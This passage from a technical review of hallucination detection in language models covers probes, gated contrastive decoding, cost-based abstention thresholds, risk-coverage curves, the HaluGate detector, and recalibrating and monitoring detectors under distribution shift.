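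A larger study, *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), found no usable effect in three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of medical questions. A linear probe on the neurons in a single layer separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.86. The signal was spread across many neurons, so once the probe had a few hundred, it made almost no difference whether they were the most informative ones or drawn at random.

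The same study then tested whether changing the activations that the probe relied on would reduce hallucination. It compared these targeted changes with changes to random neurons and unrelated directions, on the same held-out questions. Targeted changes moved the model's output by 0.012 on the study's scale and random ones by 0.008, and the 95% interval for the difference (−0.0002 to 0.0096) includes zero. Stronger steering didn't improve accuracy either. In 16 combinations of model and question set, targeted steering was never significantly better than the controls.

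The signal may also be harder to read than the overall AUROCs suggest. Meditron-7B's probe had an AUROC of 0.80 across all questions, but only 0.61 and 0.58 within the two sets of exam questions. Meditron got 74% of one exam set wrong and 5% of another set, so a probe could score well overall just by recognising which set a question came from. Steering still failed with Llama-3.1-8B, which is a better test of the argument because its probe also worked within the exam sets (AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.79).

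Vankadaru and colleagues changed only one layer at a time, and steering several might work better. They also kept the answers short, and some comparisons had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, too few to detect a modest effect. Even so, a high AUROC clearly isn't enough reason to expect that steering along the same signal will correct the answer. The probe may be detecting that a question is hard, and removing the trace of difficulty from the hidden state doesn't make the question easier.

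### Correcting image descriptions only when the risk is high

Hu and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of selective and constant correction. Their HALMES system switches contrastive decoding on and off while a model describes an image. Its score uses five kinds of attention feature: the share of attention on the image in each of 1,152 attention heads, attention to the prompt, attention to the text so far, the ratio of text attention to image attention, and how widely the attention is spread.

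To train the detector, Hu and colleagues had the model describe 5,000 images and used CHAIR to find the objects it mentioned that weren't in them. Each mentioned object gives one training example, made up of the tokens before its name, so the detector learns to recognise the signs that a hallucination is coming. Attention was more widely spread before an absent object than before a present one, and the difference grew as the name came closer. Before an absent object, attention to the image was weaker in the early layers but stronger in the middle and late ones.

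During generation, HALMES works as follows at each step:

1. It takes the features of the most recent tokens and summarises each one over this window by its average, its average over the last five tokens, its spread, its trend and its maximum.
2. A small neural network turns the summary into a score between 0 and 1.
3. If the gate is closed, it opens after the score has exceeded the upper threshold for a set number of steps. If it is open, it closes after the score has been below the lower threshold for a set number of steps.
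4. The model uses contrastive decoding while the gate is open and ordinary decoding while it is closed.

On Qwen3VL-8B, the detector had an AUROC of 0.913, a recall of 86.4% and a false-alarm rate of 12.9%. These figures may be somewhat high. Hu and colleagues describe splitting the training and validation data by label, not by image, so overlapping examples from the same description could appear in both sets.

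The gate was also open at about 70% of steps, far more often than the detector's recall and false-alarm rate imply. If about 14% of the objects mentioned are absent, a detector with those rates should flag about 23% of the examples. Hysteresis explains some of the gap. The detector also judges every position in the text, although it was trained only on passages that end just before an object's name.

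Because the gate is open so often, the important control is a correction that is active equally often but at arbitrary times. Hu and colleagues ran this on 100 images and averaged the results over five versions of contrastive decoding:

| Contrastive decoding | C_I | C_S | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.45% | 37.02% | 38.77% |
| At every step | 13.11% | 36.44% | 40.68% |
| At a random 70% of steps | 14.60% | 36.85% | 40.80% |
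| At 7 of every 10 steps, in blocks | 14.67% | 36.48% | 41.03% |
| When HALMES opens the gate | 12.29% | 32.40% | 44.81% |

HALMES's descriptions had the lowest share of absent objects and also covered more of the objects present, so the improvement didn't come from describing less. Correction at random times was no better than no correction. Timing therefore mattered much more here than in EGDR.

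With 100 images and no confidence intervals, the size of the effect is uncertain. Random correction at 30%, 50%, 70% and 100% of steps gave a C_I of 13.90, 13.90, 14.60 and 13.11. This irregular pattern suggests that chance alone can move C_I by half a point or more. The controls also don't match where in a description the gate tends to open. If it opens mostly in the later sentences, where mentions of absent objects may be more common, a simple rule based on position might work as well. Replaying the gate's on-off pattern from one image while the model describes another would test this.

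On a larger set of 500 images, four of the five constant corrections raised Qwen3VL-8B's C_S above the 33.6% it had without correction. With the gate, all five lowered it, to between 29.0% and 31.8%. Hu and colleagues found that, in most settings, HALMES rescued about 60% of the answers that constant correction had damaged. It also damaged some answers that constant correction had improved.

The results were less favourable elsewhere. On AMBER, another test of image descriptions, all five gated versions did worse than the uncorrected Qwen3VL-8B, with hallucinations in 37.3% to 40.0% of descriptions compared with 35.6%. On MMHal-Bench, which asks varied questions about images, the gate reduced hallucinated answers by 10.4 percentage points with one version of contrastive decoding but increased them by 5.34 points with another, called SID. The percentages are consistent with runs of fewer than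 100 answers, so the SID increase would be about four answers.

The choice of thresholds looks fragile too. In a calibration test, 31% of descriptions contained a hallucination when the two thresholds were 0.10 apart, compared with 45% at a gap of 0.05 and 46% at 0.15. There is no obvious reason why both a smaller and a larger gap should be so much worse, so the result at the chosen gap of 0.10 may be partly luck. Generation with HALMES was also slightly slower than with constant correction.

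### When the alarm comes after the error

Contrastive decoding and steering affect only the tokens generated after they are applied. Suppose the biography's false birth date ends at token 62 and the alarm comes at token 72, a delay typical of Itkin's best detectors. The false date stays in the text, along with anything the model has already based on it. Correcting the output from token 73 onwards could even make the text worse by adding a true date that contradicts the false one.

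Akarlar's small patching experiment suggests that false answers are hard for a model to leave. If so, a gate that closes as soon as the score falls may end the intervention too early. This is a reason to make the gate wait before closing, as HALMES does.

The safer response to a late alarm is to delete the text back to the estimated onset of the hallucination and rewrite it, but the model needs new information to do this well. On Akarlar's test prompts, a plain retry would usually have repeated the mistake. DioR avoids this by adding documents before the model continues. If the alarm was false, deletion risks losing a correct passage that a highlight would have left intact.

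An earlier alarm avoids the problem, and both HALMES and DioR's early classifier are designed to provide one. HALMES learns from the tokens before an object's name, while DioR's classifier assesses the question. The drawback is that these earlier alarms are less specific.

### From image descriptions to other text

HALMES and EGDR work in a favourable setting. The image contains the correct information, and a method can contrast it with a blurred or masked version. A list of everyday objects makes automatic labelling possible. The errors are also fairly independent: a model that adds a bench to a park scene can still describe the dog correctly, whereas a wrong step in a calculation usually makes the later steps wrong too.

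Summaries and answers based on documents share some of these features. A system could measure attention to the document instead of the image, and use a copy of the prompt without the document as the degraded input. The detector would need new training data and thresholds, and it would have to catch wrong dates and relations as well as unsupported names. When the user supplies no source, there are no image or document tokens to measure attention to, and the model may never have learned the fact. In that case, the results on retrieval for text models are more relevant than the image-model results.

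Eshraghi and colleagues found evidence that timing matters when steering the toxicity and emotion of text. DioR's comparison and the test by Yocam and colleagues concern false statements in text, but neither includes a control that intervenes equally often at random moments. Vankadaru and colleagues' controls randomized which neurons to change, but not when to change them.

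## Weighing missed hallucinations against unnecessary interventions

An engineer can limit a detector's false-alarm rate to 5%, but whether 5% is a good target depends on how much harm each kind of error does, how often the model hallucinates, and how often the intervention works.

### A threshold from costs

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being hallucinated, and the system withholds any answer that raises an alarm. The alarm does harm only if the answer was correct, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of one false alarm. Showing the answer does harm only if it was hallucinated, so the expected cost is p × C_miss. Withholding is cheaper when:

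p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed hallucination and an unnecessary intervention are equally harmful, the threshold for intervening is a 50% probability of hallucination. If a missed hallucination is 20 times as harmful, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

A medical assistant might need a threshold that low, because an invented dose can injure a patient, while a doctor who gets no answer loses a few minutes checking a reference book. In a brainstorming tool, the user discards most suggestions anyway, so suppressing a good idea may do more harm than showing a false one. If a false alarm there is four times as harmful as a miss, the threshold is 80%. The harm also varies between questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong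 capacity limit for an elevator.

C. Chow derived this kind of rule in 1970 for systems that may decline to classify an input. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a form in which an error has a loss of 1, declining has a loss of c, and the system declines when its probability of error is at least c. Declining adds a loss of c if the system would have been right and reduces the loss by 1 − c if it would have been wrong, so the formula above also gives a threshold of c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows c to vary between inputs, so a medical assistant could use a threshold of 4.8% for doses and 50% for the history of medicine.

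The rule depends only on whether p is above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 4.8%, confusing 60% with 90% does not change the decision, but confusing 3% with 7% does. An engineer therefore has to check calibration near the threshold, because it can be poor there even when it is good on average across all scores.

Chow also assumed exact probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates contain large errors. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an alternative in which the engineer uses labelled examples to measure recall and false alarms at each possible cut-off on the raw score, then picks the cut-off with the lowest total cost.

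### When the intervention can fail

Withholding an answer always removes the hallucination, but a correction such as steering or retrieval can fail. Suppose it repairs a share r of hallucinated answers and turns a share b of correct ones into hallucinations. Repairing one answer gains as much as spoiling another loses, so the costs cancel. Correction pays when p × r is greater than (1 − p) × b, or:

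p > b / (r + b)

If correction repairs 30% of wrong answers (r) and spoils 5% of right ones (b), it does more good than harm only when the chance that an answer is wrong exceeds about 14%. Correcting every answer from a model that is wrong 10% of the time would repair 30 of every 1,000 answers and spoil 45.

Each correction also takes time and computation. If we value these at 2% of the value of a repaired answer, the threshold rises to (0.05 + 0.02) / 0.35, or 20%.

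A system may also be able to choose whether to leave an answer alone, correct it or withhold it. The table shows the choice with the lowest expected loss for the same r and b, ignoring running costs and assuming that the system can't check whether a correction worked.

| Use | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Leave alone | Correct | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical assistant | 20 | p below 4.8% | never | p above 4.8% |
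| Reference tool | 3 | p below 14% | p from 14% to 31% | p above 31% |
| Brainstorming tool | 0.25 | p below 14% | p above 14% | never |

Correction is never the best choice for the medical assistant. It makes 5% of correct answers wrong, so correcting even an answer that was certainly right would raise its chance of being wrong above the 4.8% limit.

The formula treats r and b as constants, but the hallucinations with the highest scores may be the hardest to repair, for example because the model never learned the fact. An engineer should therefore measure both rates on the answers that would trigger the correction.

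### How common hallucinations are

Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, the detector raises 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so 47% of its alarms are correct. If only 10 are hallucinated, it raises 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so 7.5% are correct. An alarm multiplies the odds of a hallucination by eight in both cases, but the odds start much lower in the second.

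An alarm that is right only 7.5% of the time can still be worth acting on, as it is for the medical assistant, where the threshold is 4.8%. A stricter cut-off may reduce the total penalty, though. The next table gives three invented cut-offs for one detector and the total penalty per 1,000 answers, counting 1 for a false alarm and 20 for a miss.

| Cut-off | Recall | False-alarm rate | Cost if 10% are hallucinated | Cost if 1% are hallucinated |
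|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 0% | 0% | 2,000 | 200 |
| Strict | 50% | 2% | 1,018 | 120 |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 490 | 139 |
| Lenient | 95% | 40% | 460 | 406 |

The lenient cut-off has the lowest expected loss when 10% of answers are hallucinated, and the strict one does when 1% are. At the 1% rate, going from strict to medium flags about 82 more answers, of which only three (3.6%) are hallucinated, below the threshold of 4.8%. The probability threshold is the same at both base rates, but the same raw score corresponds to a lower probability when hallucinations are rarer.

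The base rate for leading models depends heavily on the questions. Kalai and colleagues tested four of these models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, with default settings. They report each model's accuracy and its accuracy minus its error rate, from which the first three columns below are derived. The last two columns show the expected results of using the detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate.

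| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong among answers given | Alarms that would be right | Unflagged answers that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% | 76% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% | 88% | 17% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% | 88% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% | 87% | 15% |

On these questions, most alarms would be right, and missed hallucinations would be a bigger problem than false alarms. Even the unflagged answers would be wrong too often for a medical assistant with a 4.8% limit. But all four models date from 2025, and a newer model answering everyday questions could be much closer to the 1% example.

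Published hallucination rates also use different denominators. The website Live in the Future lists GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge. These figures add up to 143%, so they can't both be shares of all questions. If the 86% refers only to questions the model didn't answer correctly, the model answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. Wrong answers would then make up 39% of the answers given, which is the base rate for a detector. The site divides 86 by 57 and reports 1.51 wrong answers for each correct one, but on this reading the ratio is 0.65.

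### Risk and coverage

When a system can decline to answer, its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk–coverage curve shows how selective risk changes as the threshold is loosened to let more answers through.

Suppose two detectors each rank the same ten answers, three of them wrong, from least to most suspicious. Detector A puts the wrong answers in places 3, 8 and 10, and detector B puts them in places 6, 7 and 8. Both have an AUROC of 0.71, because each ranks the wrong answer as more suspicious in 15 of the 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

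| Answers shown | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with detector A | 0% | 33% | 20% | 17% | 14% | 25% | 30% |
| Risk with detector B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 29% | 38% | 30% |

If at most 10% of the answers shown may be wrong, detector B allows five answers and detector A only two. If the limit is 15%, A allows seven and B still only five. The better detector depends on the limit, so you can't choose between them by AUROC. AUROC also doesn't account for the base rate of hallucinations or how harmful each kind of error is, so you can't use it to set the threshold.

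Detector A does badly at strict targets because it ranks one wrong answer among the safest. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions each from general trivia, biomedical research and medical exam sets. The scores included semantic entropy, computed from ten sampled answers, and the output of a probe trained to predict from the prompt's hidden state whether the answer would be correct. A small classifier combined the two.

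For each target risk between 5% and 30%, Phillips and colleagues chose the loosest threshold that met the target on calibration questions, then measured the risk on test questions. The table gives the trivia results. The last three columns show the average gap between the actual and target risk, in percentage points.

| Model | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, probe | AUROC, both | Gap, semantic entropy | Gap, probe | Gap, both |
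|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 21.5 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

For Gemma, semantic entropy and the probe had the same AUROC, but the gap was three times as large with semantic entropy. For Qwen, combining the two gave the highest AUROC and the largest gap. Many of Qwen's wrong answers had a semantic entropy of zero, as did many of its correct ones, so no threshold on semantic entropy could separate them. With Ministral on the biomedical questions, the entropy-based scores could bring the risk down to 15% only if the system declined nearly all of them.

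These results support the claim in the title, but the proposed remedy is less reliable than Phillips and colleagues suggest. They report that adding the probe to entropy-based scores consistently raises AUROC. In their detailed results, adding it to semantic entropy raised AUROC in only 5 of 12 combinations of model and question set, and narrowed the gap in only 5. Adding it to the average log-probability, which takes less compute, raised AUROC in 10 of 12. On the medical questions, the models were wrong 77% to 83% of the time, and no score came within 19 points of the targets on average. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so the risk at a strict threshold may be estimated from a few dozen answers.

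### Stating the threshold in the question

An operator could also give the threshold to the model and let it decide when to decline. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Under the proposal, each question would state a confidence target t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a mistake would lose t / (1 − t) points, so the model should answer only if it is more than t confident.

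This is the cost-based threshold in another form. When t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2), so answering raises the expected score only if the probability of error is below 25%. The medical assistant's 4.8% threshold corresponds to a t of about 0.95 and a penalty of 20 points.

Kalai and colleagues showed in 2026 how accuracy scores discourage caution. They had each model answer each question twice and withheld the answer unless the model judged its two responses consistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9%, but it also cut correct ones from 71% to 61%, so the model would score lower on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. Ignoring the extra model calls, the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as withholding a correct one. For the other three models, the threshold is even lower.

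The four models declined more often when the prompt stated a higher target. But at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so declining every question would have scored higher.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives evidence that smaller models hardly use the stated target. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a target of 0.75, they declined 20% of questions. When the prompt also limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that restriction, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share of questions declined by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered the share by 5.5 points, although the rule requires models to decline more often when the target is higher.

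The models may have failed to apply the threshold, or they may have lacked an accurate estimate of how likely they were to be right. Moon therefore stated in the prompt the probability that the model's own answer was correct and asked whether to give it. The models averaged 0.037 on a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the target. This suggests that lacking an accurate estimate wasn't the only problem, although some of the models also relied on their own estimates instead of the stated probability.

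Larger models may do better. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o declined to answer more often when its confidence was low, even without a stated threshold. But Moon cites a result from the same research in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a stated threshold of 10%. If this test had four answer options, like the study's basic test, even a blind guess would be right 25% of the time, which is above the threshold, so GPT-4o should have answered every question.

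Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model. The system prompted the model to judge whether its answer was true, converted the response into a calibrated probability, and gave the answer only if that probability exceeded the target. Coverage fell as the target rose, as it should, from 46% of questions at a target of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. This worked clearly better than the "I abstain" line at 0.5, but at 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of. The method also requires labelled answers to questions like those the system will receive.

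Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold in real prompts. An operator who wants one for a product must choose it, and can apply it through a detector whether or not the model follows an instruction to use it.

### A deployed detector and the people who read its warnings

HaluGate is a detector for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. It checks a finished answer against data the model obtained from a tool, such as a database. In an example from vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, the tool returns the Eiffel Tower's construction dates as 1887–1889 and its height as 330 metres, but the model writes 1950 and 500 metres.

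HaluGate first uses a small classifier to decide whether the prompt asks for facts, which prevents false alarms on poems and opinions. A second model labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. A third compares each flagged passage with the tool's data, and HaluGate drops the flag if the data support the passage. The whole check usually takes 76 to 162 milliseconds. If there are no tool data, HaluGate can only mark the answer as unverified.

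The token-level model has an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 59%. By vLLM's account, it misses nearly half of hallucinations, and a third of its flags are false. The third model can remove false flags but can't recover a missed hallucination, so the full system misses at least as many hallucinations as the token-level model. vLLM reports no precision or recall for the full system.

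An F1 score doesn't show whether the detector is good enough for a given use. If two-thirds of flags are right, acting on a flag is worthwhile as long as a false alarm does less than twice as much harm as a miss. A warning easily meets that condition, but blocking is harder to justify because it removes the whole answer, and a long answer has more chances to contain a false flag. Precision also depends on the base rate of hallucinations. If they were ten times rarer in a product than in the test data, only about one flag in six would be right.

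HaluGate lets the operator choose whether to attach a warning for other software to read, insert one into the answer, block the answer, or only log the problem. But detection errors also affect other people. If a medical assistant misses an invented dose, the patient may be injured. A false alarm wastes the doctor's time, and if it triggers a larger model, the operator pays for the second answer. Developers lose leaderboard points when their model declines a question it could have guessed. An operator who considers only complaints about withheld answers and the price of extra computation will set the threshold for intervening too high to protect the patient adequately.

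Too low a threshold can also leave patients less safe, because people who see mostly false alarms tend to stop checking them. Hospitals know this problem from bedside monitors and call it alarm fatigue. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated and a doctor is willing to check 50 alarms. A detector with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% raises 170 alarms. If the doctor checks 50 of them at random, she finds about 24 hallucinations. A stricter threshold, with a recall of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, raises only 49 alarms. The doctor can check them all and finds 40 hallucinations, even though the detector catches half as many as before.

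## When a calibrated rule stops being valid

An engineer sets a threshold using past answers and applies it to future ones, so the threshold can fail when the system or its use changes. Xie notes that after deployment, users may ask about new topics, the documents the system searches may change, the developer may update the model, or someone may try to mislead it. A long conversation can have the same effect, because by the fiftieth question the model is working from text unlike anything in a calibration set of single questions.

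### More hallucinations or different scores

A change may affect how often the model hallucinates or what the scores mean. The detector in the earlier example had a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and was calibrated when 10% of answers were hallucinated. The table shows three ways these figures could change.

| Situation | Hallucinated answers | Recall | False-alarm rate | Answers flagged | Flags that are right |
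|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At calibration | 10% | 80% | 10% | 17% | 47% |
| Hallucinations become more common | 20% | 80% | 10% | 24% | 67% |
| Correct answers get higher scores | 10% | 80% | 18% | 24% | 33% |
| Hallucinated answers get lower scores | 10% | 40% | 10% | 13% | 31% |

When hallucinations only become more common, the threshold still gives the same recall and false-alarm rate, and a conformal guarantee on either still holds. But a score that the engineer had converted to a probability is now wrong. The correction needs only the new base rate:

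new odds = old odds × (odds of hallucination now / odds of hallucination at calibration)

For example, a score might mean a 50% chance of hallucination when 10% of answers are hallucinated. If that rate falls to 1%, the same score means an 8% chance. In the cases in the last two rows of the table, the scores themselves have changed, so the engineer has to move the threshold or retrain the detector.

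The share of answers flagged rises to 24% both when hallucinations become more common and when correct answers get higher scores, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Checking a sample of flagged answers would, since 67% of them are hallucinations in the first case and 33% in the second.

The last row is more dangerous because the fall in alarms looks like an improvement. Alarms would also fall to 13% if the model hallucinated in only 4.3% of its answers. Checking flagged answers hardly helps distinguish the two cases, since 31% of flags would be right in the last row and 26% if the model had improved. The operator has to check some unflagged answers too, because 7% of them would be wrong in the last row and 1% if the model had improved.

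A change in the base rate can also make a detector appear to fail. In Cherif's benchmark, models hallucinated in 93% of answers to scientific questions but in only 5 of 200 answers to common-sense ones. Thresholds tuned on topics with many hallucinations reached an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on similar topics and 0.06 on common sense. A detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate on both kinds of question would have an F1 of 0.89 on the scientific ones and 0.28 on the common-sense ones, so F1 is a poor way to test whether a threshold transfers.

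### New topics, settings and documents

A new topic can shift the scores of ordinary answers even when the detector still separates good answers from bad. *SpecGuard* (2026) reports this for a detector of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The detector's AUROC was 0.87 on news summaries and at least 0.96 on three other kinds of task. But harmless prompts scored differently on each kind, partly because a summary has more plausible continuations than a mathematical solution. A threshold set on one task could therefore be badly wrong on another.

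Hallucination scores based on entropy also depend on the number of plausible continuations, so they probably have the same weakness. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) raises the problem for jailbreak detectors, which look for prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A threshold that rarely flags harmless prompts from a curated test set may flag many more from real users. If the score still ranks hallucinations above correct answers on a new topic, the engineer can keep the detector and recalibrate its threshold on correct answers from that topic.

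Without labels for the new topic, the engineer can reweight the old ones. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones. If the two groups are the same size, an old prompt that the classifier gives an 80% chance of being new counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times in the calibration ranking, and one with a 20% chance counts 0.25 times. On multiple-choice questions, this reweighting met the error target more reliably than ordinary calibration.

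The method assumes that only the mix of prompts changes, and that each prompt's relation to the right answer stays the same. It could correct for a sudden increase in medical questions, but not for a model update that changes the scores on all questions.

Scores can change without retraining if an operator quantizes the model, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory, or changes the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely tokens. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested 12 combinations of these settings on eight small models. For each multiple-choice question, a conformal rule kept the answer options to which the model gave a high enough probability, with a threshold meant to keep the right option 90% of the time. Dropping the right option is equivalent to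 a false alarm.

In one test, Doula and Mühlhäuser ran the models with heavy quantization and a temperature of 0.5. The rule kept the right option 90.2% of the time when they had calibrated it under those settings. With thresholds from the other 11 combinations of settings, but the same questions and trained models, it did so 63.9% of the time on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

Changing the temperature can invalidate an entropy threshold. Suppose a model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.85. A threshold of 0.9 would flag the token before the change but not after it, although the model itself is unchanged.

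The average of 63.9% includes fourfold changes in temperature, so smaller changes may do less harm. On other models and question sets, a mismatch had little effect or made the rule keep the right option too often, so an engineer can't apply a standard correction. Recalibrating whenever the settings change is safest. If they vary unpredictably, the engineer can calibrate under each combination of settings and use the highest threshold. This keeps false alarms within the limit under every combination but misses more hallucinations.

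A changed document store can affect either the hallucination rate or the scores. If pages disappear, the model may hallucinate more often. If the store still holds an old refund policy, the model may repeat it, and a detector that compares answers with documents will give the outdated answer a low score. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because correct answers that match their documents get the same low scores, so the operator has to keep the documents up to date.

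### Moving the threshold as labels arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a way to adjust a conformal threshold after each mistake. The rule has a working error level, which starts at the target and determines where the threshold lies in the ranking of calibration scores. After each labelled example, the level changes as follows:

new level = old level + step size × (target − observed error)

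The observed error is 1 if the rule made a mistake and 0 if it didn't. When the aim is to limit false alarms, the examples are correct answers, and flagging one is a mistake. Suppose the target is 0.05, the step size is 0.01 and the level is currently 0.05:

- After a false alarm, the new level is 0.05 + 0.01 × (0.05 − 1) = 0.0405.
- After a correct answer that raised no alarm, it is 0.05 + 0.01 × (0.05 − 0) = 0.0505.

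With 999 calibration scores, the false alarm moves the threshold from the 950th smallest score to the 960th. Nineteen correct answers without an alarm then bring the level back, so the level is stable when one correct answer in 20 raises an alarm, the 5% target.

The update needs labels after the fact because an alarm can be correct. If the flagged answer was hallucinated, this version of the rule should leave the level unchanged. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock-market volatility, where the true value becomes known soon after each prediction. But a chatbot's operator usually has to pay someone to check answers, and may never learn whether a withheld answer was correct.

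User complaints are a poor substitute because people rarely report when a correct answer raises no alarm. Six reported false alarms in a row would lower the level from 0.05 to below zero, and the rule would then flag nothing.

Gibbs and Candès prove that the average error approaches the target over time, however the data change. With the settings above, the gap after T labelled examples is at most 96/T. After 1,000 correct answers, the average false-alarm rate could therefore still be as high as 14.6%, and guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point takes 9,600 correct answers. A step size of 0.05 reduces the limit to 20/T, but a single false alarm then moves the level from 0.05 to 0.0025, which makes the threshold erratic.

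These are worst cases. With a step size of 0.005, error rates in the stock-market tests differed from the target by about as much as chance alone would produce. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives a bound on shorter-term performance that doesn't require knowing the size of the shifts in advance.

The guarantee covers only the kind of error the rule tracks. If the scores stop separating correct answers from hallucinated ones, the rule can still keep false alarms at 5%, but it will flag only about 5% of hallucinations.

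### Monitoring the error rate across many answers

In a discussion article that reports no experiments, Xie proposes monitoring a deployed system for changes and suspending the old guarantees after an alarm until the engineer has rebuilt them on new data. In the meantime, the operator could send answers to human reviewers or switch off the affected feature. The monitor could track the detector's calibration error, the rate of human corrections, or how well answers agree with the retrieved documents.

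Scores are the easiest quantity to monitor because they need no labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests this on classifiers that screen text for safety. The monitor eventually raised an alarm on all 800 streams with a shift. In 694 of them, the alarm came after the shift and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. The false-alarm rate was between 2% and 10%, depending on the classifier. But an alarm shows only that the scores have changed, so the operator still needs labels to find out whether errors have become more common.

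Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels needed by adding the judgements of another language model. The judge assesses many unlabelled answers, and a few labelled ones show how far it is off:

estimated error rate = judge's rate on unlabelled answers + (true rate − judge's rate on labelled answers)

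Suppose the judge marks 12% of 1,500 unlabelled answers as wrong. Among 100 labelled answers, people mark 15 as wrong and the judge marks 11. The estimated error rate is then 12% + (15% − 11%) = 16%. A poor judge makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample. The full method also adjusts how much weight the judge gets.

The monitor raises an alarm when there is high statistical confidence that the average error rate since monitoring began exceeds the original rate by more than a set tolerance. In a test on a small model answering benchmark questions, each step supplied one labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. Harder questions began at step 200, and the true average error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 when it used only the labelled answers.

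The judge shortened the delay from about 250 steps to 220. The judge's quality also mattered, since the alarm came at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 as the judge and at step 509 with the weakest judge tested. Among runs without a harmful change, the share that raised a false alarm stayed below the 15% target. Zhang and colleagues' default setting allows a 25% chance of a false alarm over a whole run, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delay.

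Averaging over the whole period also makes the monitor slow to detect a rise in errors after a long period with few errors. If the error rate is 10% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 333 steps to pass 15%. After 10,000 steps at 10%, it takes 3,333. An operator could restart the monitor regularly, but each restart adds a new chance of a false alarm.

### Monitoring by betting

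Repeating a test designed for a single use causes false alarms. An operator who runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the tests are independent. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that avoids this problem by treating evidence of a change as winnings in a game.

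Suppose a hallucination detector normally flags 10% of answers, and the monitor bets that this share has risen. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by:

1 + 2 × (result − 0.10)

The result is 1 if the detector flagged the answer and 0 otherwise, so the wealth is multiplied by 2.8 after a flagged answer and by 0.8 after an unflagged one. If the detector still flags 10% of answers, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, and the game is fair. If it now flags 30%, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 20 answers.

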